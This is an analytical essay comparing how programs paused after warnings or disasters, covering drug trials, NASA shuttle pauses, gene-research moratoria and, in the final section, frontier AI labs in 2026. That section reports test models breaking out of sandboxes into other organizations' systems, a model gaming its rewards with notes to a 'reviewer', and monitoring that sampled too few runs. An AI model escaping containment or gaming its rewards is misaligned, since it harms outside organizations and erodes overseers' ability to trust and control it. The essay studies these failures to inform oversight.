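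To slow a program, a disaster also has to be hard to hide. The Sverdlovsk accident killed people in a large city, but the state could blame the deaths on tainted meat, and the program continued. Fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, and millions of Chinese saw pictures of the Wenzhou train crash. For frontier AI, this suggests that worrying test results kept inside a laboratory would be less likely to trigger a slowdown than a public accident.

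The quickest responses also caused fairly little disruption, since refusing new permits for a few months leaves existing reactors, trains and jobs in place. None of these cases shows a one-party state quickly ending a secret weapons program that its military wanted. Seven cases are also too few to settle whether one-party states stop faster or slower, especially when these governments are good at hiding both accidents and cancellations.

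### Are democracies any better?

Private warnings fail in democracies too. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the confused operators cut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and survived. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that built the reactor, urged his managers to send operators new instructions. The managers still had not sent them by March 1979, when a very similar sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

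Japan's largest power company was also warned, in 2008, when its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach almost 16 meters at Fukushima, far above what the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more study. The company gave the regulator the 2008 estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The difference is clearer after an accident. The IAEA panel contrasted the far-reaching changes that followed Three Mile Island with the Soviet Union's failure to learn from that accident. It also judged that an independent regulator with real powers could have helped prevent Chernobyl. Japan's experience suggests that elections don't guarantee such a regulator.

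Democracies seem to have a larger advantage when the harm is spread across many people who can complain about it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, and India, though very poor, has had nothing like the Great Leap famine since independence. The two biological weapons programs also differed in this respect. A congressman could demand answers from the Army after the sheep deaths in Utah, but no member of the Soviet parliament was free to do the same after the human deaths in Sverdlovsk.

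## When do companies stop risky research on their own?

Drug companies abandon most of the drugs they test on people, and trial records often show when. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it normally runs three phases of trials. Phase I checks safety on a few dozen people, Phase II tests whether the drug works on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III repeats the test on up to several thousand. The company can stop at any point. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 Phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, each for one drug and one disease. Among those with enough time to reach an outcome, companies formally ended 37% and advanced 20% to Phase III. Many of the rest were "zombie" projects, neither advanced nor officially dropped.

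### Small firms with one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, found that small companies were slower to drop weak drugs than large ones. The theory of soft budget constraints suggests the opposite, because small companies depend on outside investors while large ones pay for research out of their profits. They studied 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing between 1990 and 2002, and classed companies with annual revenue below $30 million as early-stage. These small firms had no drugs on the market and often only one in trials.

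| | Large firms | All small firms | Small firms with at least $30 million in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumors shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase II drugs that entered Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple model. Let p be the chance that a Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the drug today. Shareholders want to continue if

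p × X − I ≥ A

The manager of a one-drug company also gains something personally by continuing, because otherwise she may lose her job. If that gain is b, she continues when

p × X − I + b ≥ A

Suppose a successful drug would pay 100, continuing to develop it costs 20, and abandoning it would yield 5. Shareholders would want at least a 25% chance of success before continuing, but a manager who personally gains 10 from continuing would accept 15%. At a large company, the executive who chooses among many drugs has no special reason to favor a bad one.

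Small firms' drugs were about as novel as those of large firms, and the few that reached the market sold about half as much in their third year. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that small firms were choosing bolder projects that would earn more when they succeeded. More than 60% of the small firms' drugs were backed by a larger company or other partner, and these drugs were about as likely to go on to Phase II as the rest. That counts against Guo, Huang and colleagues' idea that joint funding makes disappointing projects easier to close.

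Money still mattered, since small firms without much cash were only slightly more likely than large ones to start Phase II. Firms with plenty of cash and nothing else to work on were the most likely to start it. A centrally mobilized program, with one goal and a rich funder, has more in common with those firms than with a large drug company. However, most of these decisions were about whether a drug worked, so they are better evidence of when companies abandon disappointing research than of when they abandon dangerous research.

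### When a rival's trial fails

When a rival's drug fails, a company is left with more of the market, but the failure is bad news if the company's own drug works the same way. To find out which effect is stronger, Krieger compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects of the same age, for the same kind of disease, without such news.

Companies became 109% more likely to end their own drug project after another company's drug failed, if both drugs had the same biological target and treated the same disease. If the drugs had the same target but treated different diseases, the increase was 17%. The failure of a drug for the same disease with a different target made no difference on average, but where few companies were competing, it made the others less likely to end their projects.

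Companies ended about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even the 109% increase leaves nearly all of them running. Companies with drugs already in Phase III did not react to Phase II failures. Even so, Krieger estimates that learning from rivals moved more than $2 billion away from projects that would otherwise have continued.

In the spring of 2018, for example, the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics cited the failure when it stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had obtained by buying another company for $1.25 billion.

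Companies also stop drug research for reasons unrelated to the drug. Mace's *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* found that publicly traded firms suspend drug projects when the stock market falls, while private firms seem not to. Firms are less likely to suspend work on drugs for life-threatening illnesses, probably because people will buy them in any economy.

### A committee that can see the results

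In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the company don't know who is getting the drug, so that their hopes don't affect the results. This also prevents the people running the trial from seeing whether the drug is killing patients. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, made up of outside experts who receive the unblinded results during the trial.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how these committees should work in a draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The company appoints the members, who should have no part in running the trial. The company and the committee agree on a charter before the committee analyzes any results, and ideally before the first patient enrolls. The charter covers how often the committee meets, who may see the data and when the committee should consider stopping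 the trial.

Checking a trial's data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, so the committee monitoring it needs statistical rules set in advance. The FDA says that stopping a trial for harm should usually require less proof than stopping it early for success. The committee can recommend continuing the trial, changing the dose, suspending enrollment until a question is settled, or ending the trial, but the company decides.

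This arrangement deals with the first two steps of a halt, noticing a danger and getting the news to a decision-maker. People whose careers depend on the drug cannot hold back the results the way Groves held back Szilard's petition. But American rules require a committee only for some emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent. The FDA also warns that a committee may be of little use in a short trial, which could end before the members have seen enough data. It suggests a planned pause before each increase in dose as one remedy. A committee overseeing an AI training run that lasts only a few months would face a similar problem.

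### Torcetrapib: 82 deaths against 51

Pfizer's experimental drug torcetrapib raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol. The company badly needed a success because the patent on Lipitor, its best-selling drug, could expire as early as 2010. It enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease in a trial, giving half of them torcetrapib with Lipitor and the other half Lipitor alone. According to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006), the monitoring committee reviewed deaths and other major events every month. Under a rule set in advance, it would act if the difference in deaths reached a p-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large only one time in a hundred.

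On Friday, 1 December 2006, the committee counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it. The groups were about the same size, so if the drug had no effect, each death was equally likely to occur in either group, like a coin toss. A split at least this uneven would then happen slightly less than 1% of the time.

Berenson (2006), in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*, reported what happened next. The committee called Pfizer on Friday evening and recommended a halt. The company's chief scientist heard at 7 a.m. on Saturday, and by 8 a.m. senior executives were discussing the results on a conference call. They decided to stop the trial less than three hours later and began notifying hospitals that afternoon. Shortly after 9 p.m., Pfizer (2006) announced that it was ending every trial of the drug and the whole development program. Pfizer had invested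 nearly $1 billion in the drug, and its chief executive had promoted it to investors two days earlier.

Pfizer acted in little more than a day, but it had almost nothing to gain by continuing, because the FDA would almost certainly not have approved a heart drug that increased deaths. The company had carried on after a weaker sign in October, when early results showed that torcetrapib raised blood pressure slightly. It called those results a "very early snapshot." After its own review late that month, the committee also allowed the trial to continue.

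### Vioxx: four years of warnings

Merck was already selling its painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA had approved in May 1999, when evidence of danger appeared. In June 2000 the agency received the results of a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, in which those taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the Senate in 2004 that the trial had no placebo group because untreated patients would have been in too much pain. Without one, the trial could not rule out Merck's preferred explanation, that naproxen had protected patients from heart attacks.

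In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck for playing down the heart risk of Vioxx, according to ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx*. The agency approved a new label that included the trial results in April 2002, nearly two years after receiving them. Merck kept selling the drug and took in $2.5 billion from it in 2003, according to The Pharma Letter.

The decisive evidence came from a placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. After about 18 months of treatment, heart attacks and strokes became more common among patients taking Vioxx. By the time the trial stopped, 45 of them had had one, compared with 25 on placebo. The monitoring committee notified Merck on 23 September 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide a week later, and its shares fell 27% that day.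 The FDA had not ordered the withdrawal. Healio's *Merck recalls rofecoxib due to increased cardiovascular risk* (2012) reprints Merck's statement that it could probably have kept selling Vioxx with another new label.

Both companies therefore acted within days of a committee's finding. Merck had delayed earlier, when its product was profitable and the warning was ambiguous, by not quickly running the trial that would have settled the matter. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, later searched British medical records from the years when Vioxx was on sale. For patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they compared Vioxx use shortly before the event with use in earlier months. This method showed an increased risk within two years of the British launch, while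 a more conventional comparison between patients took three years. However, the researchers already knew which harms to look for, while Merck's critics in 2001 could only suspect them.

More than 80 million people took Vioxx. Estimates of the American death toll range from about 10,000 (*Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*) to between 40,000 and 60,000 (*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*). In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, less than two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate. Merck had stopped selling the drug three years earlier, so the settlement came too late to influence its decision to keep selling.

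### Leaded gasoline and robotaxis

Leaded gasoline mostly harmed people who had no say in whether drivers bought it, whereas people who take a drug are its maker's customers. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous when General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned the fuel.

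The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive, suspended sales in May 1925 while the US surgeon general looked into the danger. At a conference that month, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust would slowly poison the public. A government-appointed committee then examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban if the government regulated the fuel properly, but called for further research because slow poisoning might take years to show. The company resumed sales later that year.

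The suspension was complete while it lasted, because Ethyl was the only supplier of the additive. It ended once the company had an official answer to the dangers that had led to the bans. Exhaust harmed the public, especially children, but that harm cost the company almost nothing, and for decades industry paid for most of the research on it. The United States did not finish banning leaded gasoline in road vehicles until 1996.

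General Motors faced another danger to bystanders in 2023, through its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for another three weeks. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country.

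Cruise resumed testing in 2024 with human drivers on board. That December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi program, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016, and moved the technical work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. The regulator had forced the pause, but General Motors ended the program for business reasons. The accident contributed to those reasons, because Cruise lost its permits, its chief executive and more than a year of progress as a result.

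### Do competitors take over the work?

Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept operating throughout and by late 2024 was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Robotaxi development in the United States continued after General Motors left.

After torcetrapib failed, three more drugs of its type went through large trials and another was heading for them in 2021, according to the review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. One of the three was Eli Lilly's evacetrapib. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that 12.9% of patients who took it had a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo.

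When Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer was still selling Celebrex, a painkiller that works in a similar way. That December, a government cancer institute stopped giving Celebrex to patients in one of its trials. The FDA said patients on the higher dose had 3.4 times the heart risk of those on placebo, but Pfizer kept Celebrex on the market.

Continuing was not necessarily reckless in these cases. Evacetrapib did not help patients, but it also did not cause the harm that torcetrapib had. A large trial published in 2016 found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than two older painkillers. A company can reasonably continue if the fault lies in its rival's version. But if the danger comes from the technology itself, a company that stops alone mostly leaves the work to others. An AI company that pauses training alone faces this problem. Krieger's result for markets with few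 competitors suggests that one company's exit can even encourage those that remain.

### What outside critics can do

Defenders of market-driven research can reply that the same competitors also make bad projects easier to expose and abandon. Drug companies learn from each other's failures, as Krieger's $2 billion estimate shows, while a program with no rivals can learn only from its own. Investors can sell their shares, as Merck's did within hours. Outside scientists can publish criticism without the company's permission, which Rotblat and the Soviet reactor engineers could not do.

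The Vioxx case partly supports this. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, outside scientists published warnings starting in 2001 and urged the FDA to require new safety tests. In 2004, researchers working with Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, found more evidence of heart risk in its patient records. But the FDA did not require the tests, and the drug stayed on sale for three years after the first published criticism. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, Merck also pressured some doctors who raised questions, sometimes by going to their deans and hinting at a loss of funding.

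Critics also depended on public institutions for much of their information. The FDA helped pay for the Kaiser study and required Merck to submit heart data from its ongoing trials. Lawsuits later uncovered internal documents showing how Merck had presented its results. Competition gave others a reason to look for problems. But companies have no general duty to publish why a project failed, so rivals and critics often learn only that it has ended.

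## What happened when work was paused and later resumed?

NASA has paused crewed flights three times after fatal accidents, for 20 to 32 months each time, and then resumed them. Biologists and their funders have also paused genetic research over dangers that had not yet hurt anyone.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restart | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1967 | Fire kills three astronauts | Crewed flights | 20 months | Safer spacecraft | Hatch, cabin air, materials |
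| Shuttle, 1986 | Loss of Challenger | All shuttle flights | 32 months | Redesigned booster joint | Joint, management, safety office |
| Shuttle, 2003 | Loss of Columbia | All shuttle flights | 30 months, then 12 more | 15 recommendations | Fuel tank, cameras, rescue plans |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists' own warning | Two kinds of experiment | 7 months | Hazards better understood or contained | Containment rules |
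| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Laboratory accidents, public debate | New federal funding for some work on three viruses | 38 months | New review policy | Extra review before funding |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Presidential order | Federal funding for "dangerous" work | 15 months, then a ban | None for banned work | Seven kinds of research lose funding for good |

### A fire on the launch pad

On 27 January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts who were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo spacecraft filled with pure oxygen. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open the hatches. Neither NASA nor its contractor had considered the test hazardous. NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* reprints a Senate committee's explanation that years of successful tests with pure oxygen had led to "overconfidence and complacency."

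A week after the Apollo 1 fire, NASA postponed crewed flights indefinitely but kept its schedule for uncrewed ones, according to a chronology on Apollo Explorer. Engineers built a hatch that opened outward, removed much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air during the countdown. Apollo 7 carried a crew into orbit in October 1968, and NASA still reached the Moon before the end of the decade, the deadline Kennedy had set.

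In April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his spacecraft's parachute failed, and the Soviet Union launched no one else for 18 months. Apollo's pause might have been harder to sustain if the Soviets had kept launching cosmonauts. Apollo therefore shows that a centrally mobilized program can pause during a race, but not that it would do so while its rival was pulling ahead.

### The night before the Challenger launch

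The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition the joint flexed, and the rings had to shift within a fraction of a second to keep hot gas from escaping. The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was about 26°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and soot had leaked past its first ring.

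The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed a conference call between NASA and Thiokol on the evening before the launch. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning and complained that the new limit might delay the launch until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

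Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Instead, its managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favor of launching. A senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat," and the managers reversed the recommendation.

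Lund later told the commission that he felt he had to prove the booster would fail, when normally Thiokol had to prove it was ready. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern. The available records would have helped him, but nobody on the call compared the warmer flights with the colder ones. Inspectors had found damage or leaks after three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and after all four colder flights.

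After the call, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought his level of management had settled the matter. Jesse Moore, the official in charge of the launch decision, did not hear about the objections either. The commission thought it highly unlikely that Aldrich and Moore would have launched if they had known all the facts. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

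### How a fault becomes normal

NASA had been flying with damaged O-rings for years. In July 1985 it formally restricted launches because of the problem, but Mulloy then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decisions leading up to the accident, called this pattern "normalization of deviance," in which people gradually come to accept a departure from their own standards as normal.

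Engineers first found damage that the shuttle's design was not supposed to allow. They analyzed it, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and let the next flight go ahead. When that flight returned safely, they treated its return as evidence that their analysis was right. They then saw later damage as something they had predicted, even when it was worse, and came to accept a wider range of damage.

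Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why this seemed reasonable at the time. The shuttle had some unexpected fault on every mission, so one more did not stand out. A flight with damage was also often followed by one with little or none. NASA did stop flying to fix plainly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it was much worse at stopping for ambiguous problems that the shuttle appeared to survive.

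Vaughan argues that people throughout NASA knew about the O-ring problem but relied on the same project engineers to judge how serious it was. She rejects the idea that managers simply hid it from their superiors. But the commission found that Moore and Aldrich did not know about the launch restriction or the waivers. Both can be true if senior managers had heard about the damage but not about how worried some engineers were.

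### The same faults seventeen years later

After the Challenger accident, NASA took 32 months to redesign and test the booster joint, and a panel of outside engineers reviewed the work. The recovery cost $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. The new joint worked on all 110 remaining shuttle flights.

The changes to NASA's organization were less durable. The commission had called for a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the safety staff still answered to the directors of their centers and depended largely on the shuttle program for money. During the 1990s, the program's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA cut jobs and passed more safety work to contractors, while construction of the International Space Station added pressure to keep to a schedule.

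In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one in ten of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Managers had come to see this as an acceptable risk, and they decided that the strike was not dangerous, despite engineers' concerns. The damaged wing failed as the shuttle returned on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the weak safety program, schedule pressure and tolerance of unexpected faults that preceded Challenger "had returned."

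Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so this finding doesn't independently confirm her theory. It also doesn't show that the 1986 reforms achieved nothing. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88. Two accidents are too few to measure a change in risk, and Vaughan warns that people looking back can't see any accidents the reforms prevented.

### Flying again with three conditions unmet

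The Columbia board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. A month before the board's report came out, NASA appointed a group of outsiders to check its progress, but gave them no power to prevent a launch. This group, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15. The other three were unmet because the fuel tank still shed debris, NASA had not sufficiently strengthened the shuttle against impacts, and astronauts had no reliable way to repair serious damage in orbit.

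NASA launched Discovery on 26 July 2005, and cameras showed a large piece of foam breaking off the tank. The foam missed the shuttle, but managers grounded the fleet the next day (Harwood, 2005, *Foam loss grounds shuttle fleet again*). The better cameras NASA had installed during the first pause helped cause a second one, which lasted about a year. Seven of the task group's 26 members were harsher than their colleagues, blaming poor leadership for persistent cultural problems and declining engineering rigor (Harwood, 2005, *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*).

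Before the next flight, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching because foam could still come off. In 1986 the warning had not reached the person making the decision, but this time the agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard the objections. He overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, as did the 20 that followed before NASA retired the shuttle in 2011.

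### A voluntary pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumors in rodents into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

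In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signers wanted the moratorium to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had ways to contain them. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed it.

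About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that some experiments were still too dangerous. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and the geneticist Roy Curtiss spent the next year developing a suitable strain. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited the scientists it funded from doing some experiments.

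Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1974, and their leaders largely knew each other. Most depended on a few public funders, so anyone who ignored the moratorium risked losing grants as well as colleagues' respect. The pause was also short and covered only part of the field, and no company was yet selling a product made with the technique. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to reach once companies dominated a field. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete for customers and investors.

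Commercial pressure began soon after the guidelines. Genentech, founded in 1976, produced human insulin in bacteria two years later. It used synthetic genes, which avoided some of the restrictions on natural human DNA. A competing Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-containment military laboratory in England.

Critics thought the Asilomar meeting had been too narrow. The organizers left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, and concentrated on laboratory accidents. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a weapons program that would use the new methods. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. A broader agenda might have prevented agreement in four days, but nonscientists could be involved, as they were in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council halted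 the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of local residents studied the question, and the city let the work resume seven months later with extra safeguards.

The feared accidents did not happen. In the late 1970s, researchers at Fort Detrick exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a tumor virus and found that the bacteria were much less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979.

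### The 2014 pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Its most controversial experiments could make viruses deadlier or more contagious. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year while governments considered new rules.

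In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious through the air in mammals. It asked researchers already doing such experiments to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying for them.

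Agencies could exempt work from the pause if they considered it urgent for public health or national security. NIH allowed ten of the 21 affected projects to continue before the pause ended. Some of these adapted the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test treatments. Researchers could also generally test naturally occurring viruses.

The government used the pause to commission a study of risks and benefits, and a federal advisory board recommended new rules. After NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services had to review projects likely to create or use enhanced viruses that could cause a pandemic. The panel met in private. It had reviewed only three projects by 2021, so the change in practice was fairly small.

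### From suspension to ban

Universities had prepared for another policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered his science office to replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The office missed the 120-day deadline by almost 11 months.

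The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026. It rules out some research "in any circumstance," so that work, previously suspended, is now cancelled. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), describes a ban on funding seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a pathogen more transmissible or better able to evade the immune system. An independent board will now review other proposals that may qualify as dangerous, instead of the funding agencies.

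The policy applies to all pathogens, whereas earlier rules used limited lists. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, says the new approach is based on the potential consequences of the research. This may catch dangers a list would miss, but it makes it harder for scientists to know in advance which experiments they can do. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could be too loose or too strict.

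Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some involve antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Without a clear standard for resuming, a project can lose its staff and samples while it waits, even if reviewers eventually decide it was safe.

### Private and foreign laboratories

Withholding government grants stops only the work that depends on them. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the Omicron version of the COVID-19 virus with an earlier strain. NIH asked why they had not sought its approval, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. The 2026 policy leaves the same gap. 虎嗅网 reports that the administration wants rules for privately funded research, but these would require an act of Congress.

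Foreign laboratories are even harder to control. In 2016, during the pause, NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, continue funding coronavirus experiments in Wuhan on the condition that researchers stop if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH relied on the people doing the work to report when that happened. It later accused EcoHealth of failing to promptly report a result that should have triggered a review, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in the experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source.

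The new policy bars federal funding for researchers in China and some other countries. This keeps American money out of dangerous work there, but China can pay for the work itself, and the United States loses the access that funders get. A funding pause would do even less to slow frontier AI, because companies pay for nearly all of it.

### What made some pauses useful?

The pauses that changed practice most had a restart condition that people could check. NASA needed a booster joint that sealed, and the DNA researchers needed ways to contain their bacteria. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium, by contrast, lasted only until Khrushchev decided to end it. Programs under pressure can still restart before meeting every condition, as NASA did when it launched Discovery with three of its 15 conditions unmet.

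Outside reviewers helped most when an organization had misjudged its own risks. The two shuttle investigations uncovered concerns that had not reached senior managers, much as data monitoring committees can see results that a drug company can't. But outside reviewers could not block shuttle launches. The Apollo review was only partly external, since NASA largely investigated itself and Congress examined its findings.

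Safety work during a pause also needs funding. NASA kept its engineers employed while they rebuilt the spacecraft, and Curtiss had funding to develop his weakened bacteria. Funding during the 2014 virus pause went mainly to a study and new review procedures, and the pause changed how research was reviewed more than it changed laboratory methods. A state program can fund safety work during a pause more easily than a small company, which may run out of money if it stops selling its only product.

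Six well-known pauses can't show how much each of these features contributed. The Challenger pause had all three, yet NASA permanently fixed the booster joint but not the organization that had kept launching with it. The Columbia board wanted NASA headquarters to pay for an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, so that a shuttle program short of money could not cut funding for its own critics.

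## What did frontier AI companies do after the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, after models they were testing got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. No one had ordered either company to stop. Both resumed most of the work within weeks, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

### A promise to pause, dropped in February

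In a policy adopted in 2023, Anthropic publicly committed to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the change in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company."

In June Anthropic wrote that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and that the world should be able to slow or pause development. It thought that if only one company paused, the main effect would be to let the others take the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The same week, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of development "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group," The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

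Two months later, both companies had stopped some training on their own. Each was repairing the systems that contained and monitored its models, which it had reason to do regardless of what its rivals did, and neither was trying to slow the whole field.

### What the companies missed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, contained it and told law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

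OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic learned from a competitor's failure, as drug companies do, but only because OpenAI had made that failure public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further incident on 4 August.

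Both companies had been monitoring their models, but not closely enough where the incidents began. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on employees' use of new models and on its main runs of reinforcement learning (RL), a stage after pre-training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its test records, after the tests had ended, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also relied largely on one safeguard, the correct setup of the test environment.

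Anthropic had seen related problems earlier in the year. In February, the month it dropped its pledge, it threw away three days of training on a model that had learned to game its rewards. The model was writing notes to a "reviewer" even on tasks that never mentioned one. By spring, staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and withdrew more than a tenth of them for repair.

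That same month, Anthropic paused most new product features and began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous job. A market-driven company thus interrupted valuable work before it had suffered a public accident.

Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In its preliminary investigation, Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents to two faults in the models, a tendency to explain away evidence that they were dealing with real systems and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier reports on its models. Like the O-ring damage before the Challenger disaster, they were known problems before they caused an accident.

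### What stopped and what continued

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
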